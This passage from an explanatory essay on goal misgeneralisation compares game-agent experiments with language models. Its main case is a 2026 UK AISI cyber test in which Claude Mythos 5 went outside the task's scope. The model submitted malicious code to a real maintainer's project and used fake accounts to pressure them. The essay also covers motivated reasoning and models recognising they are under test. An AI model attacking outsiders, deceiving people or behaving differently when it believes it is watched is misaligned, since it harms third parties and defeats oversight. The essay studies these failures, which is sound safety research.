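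MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen a less artificial version of this. After safety training on ordinary conversations, their cheating model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. More varied safety training reduced the problem, much as placing the coins randomly had in CoinRun.

### The Mythos 5 incident

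In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The model was given a long task in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

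In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined for the institute whether this belief explained the attack. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another model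 simulated the outside world's responses. In separate runs, they asked the model under investigation directly about the situation.

By about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only made preparations. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

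Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The models made bad arguments only for the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task.

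Some other models behaved similarly, though less often. The institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider to solve a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. In Anthropic's own replays of the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

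The two models that never delivered malicious code held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5's reasoning mainly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mainly mentioned practical obstacles. A low attack rate can therefore come from a lack of skill or opportunity as well as from respect for the limits of the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might attack more often.

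### Does the incident fit the definition?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires competent pursuit of an unintended goal, the ability to pursue the intended one, and correct feedback. Mythos 5 fairly clearly meets the first condition. Its attack failed, but it planned and carried out many steps, and its behaviour fits the goal of completing the challenge by any available route.

The intended goal was to complete the challenge within its limits. Mythos 5 may not have been able to do that, since it turned to the outside project only after other attempts had failed. But it could have stopped and reported failure. The explicit instruction not to attack prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs, and a change of prompt counts as tuning under the definition. So it seems to have been capable of respecting the limits.

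A false belief that the maintainer was simulated could still explain part of the model's conduct. Attacking a simulated person is different from attacking a real one, and Bellot and colleagues showed that a harmful choice doesn't necessarily reveal a harmful goal. The replays make this explanation less convincing, because the attack continued where the model's answers described the maintainer as real. They don't rule it out, because a model's answers in a separate run may differ from what it represents while working. Its written reasoning may also not reliably show what caused its actions.

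If the researchers are right about motivated reasoning in Mythos 5, the model's beliefs are hard to separate from its goals, because its aim of finishing the task seems to have influenced what it concluded about the world. A CoinRun agent that was certain coins lie only at the far end of the level would also be mistaken, but its goal would not have caused the mistake.

The classification depends on whether the feedback was correct, which is unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Anthropic's alignment training may have worked for direct questions but carried over badly to long, difficult tasks. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and it resembles what MacDiarmid and colleagues observed after safety training based on conversations. Alternatively, training may have favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task. In that case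 the reward reinforced the fault, which is reward misspecification. Both explanations could be true of the same model. The institute's researchers did not have enough detail about Anthropic's training to settle the question, and they call their evidence for these causes indirect.

### Are the game experiments too simple to be useful?

The main reason to expect the findings to carry over is that the same logic of training applies to language models. Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous training environments doesn't depend on the agent being small or playing games. Gopher's needless question is an example of the same ambiguity in a language model, and the experiments with permission to cheat show that something other than the rewarded behaviour can determine what a model learns.

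The method of the game experiments has also carried over to language models. Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun without changing the rest of the game. Järviniemi and colleagues changed only the information Mythos 5 had about the maintainer in its task. Each change made it possible to distinguish between two explanations that the original situation could not separate.

Some of the concerns also now seem less remote. In 2022, Shah and colleagues imagined an AI programmer that resorted to hacking and bribery in pursuit of its goal of getting people to accept its code. They thought the story was unlikely to happen as written. Four years later, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real person to accept its code. The resemblance is only partial, because acceptance was a means of completing a challenge, not the model's final aim. The incident shows that models can find such strategies, but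 gives little evidence about how they acquire the goals behind them.

A sceptic can reply that the failures of game-playing agents and language models can be described in similar terms but may have quite different causes. A CoinRun agent has never encountered the idea of a coin outside the game, and nobody can explain its task to it, whereas language models have read a great deal about what people want. When Mythos 5 acted badly, it could often state correctly what was wrong with its action. This looks more like a failure to act on knowledge of the intended goal than a lack of that knowledge. The nearest parallel in the games is the CoinRun agent whose critic assigned a high value to the end wall while its actor steered it straight through the wall, but neither part represented what the designers wanted.

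The preferences of game agents are also a poor guide to how language models behave. Details such as image resolution influenced whether agents preferred colours or shapes, and nothing similar determines whether a language model respects the limits of a task. Researchers built most of the games to produce the failure, so Shah and colleagues ask for more systematic studies, for example of how the failure changes with scale.

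The evidence on scale is mixed. In the institute's scenarios, attacks became more frequent from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but then became rare in Anthropic's later models. Better training may have caused that fall, but the later models' outputs also mentioned much more often that the scenario might be an alignment test. Mythos 5's outputs mentioned this in only 2% of runs.

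Language models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. The game experiments did not have this problem, because a CoinRun agent cannot recognise a level with a moved coin as an experiment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its attack rate hard to interpret.

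The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The games are good evidence that correct rewards can be consistent with more than one goal, and that an agent can remain skilled in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. They provide almost no basis for estimating how often a language model will learn a wrong goal, or which one it will learn. That would require experiments on language models in which researchers know the whole training history, keep the reward correct and vary one feature at a time. The work on reward hacking and insecure code comes closest, but in both cases the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad behaviour.
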